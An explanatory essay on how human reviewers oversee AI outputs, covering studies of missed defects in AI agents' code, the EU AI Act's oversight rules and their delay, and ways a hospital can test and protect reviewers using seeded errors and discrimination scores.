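A low threshold doesn't help much if a reviewer cannot recognize a mistake. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to find. Another reading was correct for a technical reason that few people knew, and only 21% accepted it.

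*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself, for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

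Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, and submitted code with the other 43 still in it. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about code with a defect they had missed as about code they had repaired.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic check, but in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's charges but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. In 40 tasks, participants did test a particular risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants failed to recognize that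 evidence five times.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants with more experience with AI agents did no better than those with less. After seeing how their first three programs had done, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

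Seeing the agent fail may also make people warier for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this evidence is only suggestive. The experiment did not measure attitudes to AI, and skeptics might have done better. But rerunning the supplied example would have revealed no more to a skeptic than to anyone else.

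People who look for evidence online about an AI's answer can become more confident in it, even when it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), this happened to participants who had been told that the AI was right most of the time but not always. In another experiment, participants who first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, but had no overall advantage. The arguments may have made them more willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

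Better displays have a similar limit. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than they had been with the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

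### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act treats excessive trust in AI as a danger. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

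The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the two delays at 16 and 12 months. The amendment also softened a training duty for companies that provide or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*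 (2026) requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. This is understandable, because oversight is meant to catch the system's errors, and a reviewer who accepts every output will miss them. But overriding a correct output can also injure someone, as when a physician sends home a patient whom the system rightly flagged. The article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a patient's health is at risk both when a reviewer accepts a wrong output and when they override a correct one.

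A duty to help reviewers stay alert therefore doesn't rule out training meant to reduce aversion. Reviewers need to know a system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Such training becomes a problem when a hospital measures its success by how often people accept the AI's advice. If a course turns reviewer A into reviewer B, the hospital may consider it a success because false alarms fall by 142.5 per 1,000 outputs, even though misses rise from 10 to 25.

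A better course would improve A's discrimination, for example by teaching her which odd-looking outputs are usually correct. She might then still catch 80% of errors while rejecting only 10% of correct outputs. Her *d*′ would rise from 1.68 to 2.12, and she would raise 95 fewer false alarms without missing more errors. To tell the two courses apart, the hospital has to count misses as well as false alarms.

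Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. A general warning to think critically did not stop people from following the adviser that was always wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. For example, a software company can warn a hospital's reviewers about relying on its system too much, but it does not decide how many cases each of them has to check in an hour.

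Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Worse, the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame for its mistakes to the people who operate it. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, then submit its case to public review.

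Hiring skeptics does not answer Green's objection. If a hospital buys a bad system because a wary nurse will be checking it, she takes the blame for what she misses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. Green may be too pessimistic about some settings, since child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County partly made up for a faulty score. But he is right to ask for evidence beforehand that oversight works. A hospital can get some by testing whether its reviewers catch known errors.

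### Distrust as part of the procedure

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux argues that AI oversight should be designed, like democratic government, on the assumption that some of the people in charge will fail. Democracies hold elections, let courts review decisions and require officials to give reasons to guard against abuses of power. Because AI overseers may also lack competence or have bad incentives, Laux's principles include requiring justifications, having several people decide together and limiting how long overseers serve.

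An oversight role makes skeptics' objections a normal part of the work, so a physician who questions an output is doing her job rather than showing a personality trait. But someone also has to check the skeptics, because they are as fallible as other overseers.

Jovchevski and colleagues focus more on the reviewer's attitude. They recommend critical trust, in which she uses the system's recommendations but is ready to reject them when other evidence counts against them. They discuss an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved accuracy 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times. Never switching would have avoided the 38 errors but lost the 29 improvements, so the experts needed a better way to decide when to switch.

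Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two tools for this. A "reflection machine" shows the reviewer questions before she acts on a recommendation, such as whether another explanation would fit the facts. A "defeater" gives her a reason to doubt the recommendation, such as a weakness in the data or evidence for a different conclusion. When the AI system rates the man with chest pain as low-risk, a defeater might display a blood test that suggests a heart attack.

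Reviewers may start to ignore defeaters if there are too many, and may answer the questions as a formality. A tool that only raises doubts may also make a reviewer quicker to reject the system's output without making her better at telling when it is wrong. A skeptic may instead need a prompt that shows her the best evidence that the system is right.

### Setting up the review

A hospital that wants to use skeptics should choose them by testing how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones. A high score on an AI-attitude scale is a poor substitute because it can mix fear with informed concern. Beck and colleagues recommend a varied group of reviewers, ideally chosen after measuring their attitudes. If measuring attitudes is impractical, they suggest a large, demographically varied group.

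Reviewers on a mixed panel should record their judgments separately before they discuss a case. Suppose the hospital rechecks any output that either of two reviewers flags, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Together, A and B would catch 90% of errors and flag 24% of correct outputs. Two reviewers like B would catch 75% of errors, nearly as many as A alone, and flag just under 10% of correct outputs, about half as many as A alone. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having a second reviewer, whatever her attitude. But the calculation fails if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Mixing skeptics with enthusiasts, and physicians with nurses, can make that less likely.

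The hospital can also limit the harm from false alarms by sending A's objections to a second reader instead of letting them reverse the AI's recommendation. A false alarm then takes up only the second reader's time. At two minutes a case, all 230 of her objections would take less than eight hours to resolve. This would not work in an emergency, when even a short delay can be dangerous.

The hospital can find out what reviewers miss by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the ordinary cases. Otherwise, when a reviewer accepts a wrong output, the miss may go unnoticed until a patient suffers. The seeded cases should be old or invented, and the software must withdraw them before anyone acts on them. They should include subtle mistakes, since a test made up of obvious ones, such as swapped digits, would make reviewers look better than they are. The hospital also needs to plant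 correct outputs that look odd, or it will reward people for rejecting everything.

Seeded errors should be rare enough that reviewers do not start to expect them. If seeding doubled the number of errors in the queue, a sensible reviewer would lower her threshold for suspecting one, and the hospital would learn how she behaves with a worse system. Reviewers should know that the hospital plants errors and should get their results soon after. Spreading the errors over the year also makes sense if wariness fades as quickly as it seemed to among the programmers.

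The hospital then has to protect people who object. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that disagreeing becomes burdensome when reviewers must justify every departure from the AI at length. They also cite physicians who risk being labeled "overprescribers" for departing from a prescribing system's recommendations. A skeptic is especially vulnerable, because most of her objections will be mistaken even when her threshold for objecting is right. The hospital should agree with reviewers in advance on how many false alarms it will tolerate for each error caught, and not penalize anyone who stays within that limit.

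Objecting should also take no more work than accepting. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones. A hospital that audits overrides can ask for a one-line reason for each override and for a random sample of accepted recommendations. If a reviewer notices the same fault in many cases, she needs a way to reach someone who can change or withdraw the system.

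Finally, the hospital should keep separate counts of misses and false alarms for each reviewer. Here is how a skeptic's results on seeded cases might change over a year.

| | Spring | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 8 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.68 | 0.25 |

The reviewer now rejects nearly everything and barely distinguishes good outputs from bad, but a hospital that counted only the errors she caught would think she had improved. Other signs of this problem are that she gives the same reason for every objection, cannot say what would make an output acceptable, or objects just as often after the system gets much better. The hospital should look for the cause before it replaces her. She may have too many cases to read properly, or a patient may have been hurt after she accepted a bad recommendation.

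The same test applies to people who like the AI. A reviewer who rejects 2 of 40 wrong outputs and 1 of 40 correct ones has a *d*′ of about 0.3, so she is hardly better at telling them apart than the skeptic was in the fall. She is less likely to attract attention because she almost never disagrees with the system.
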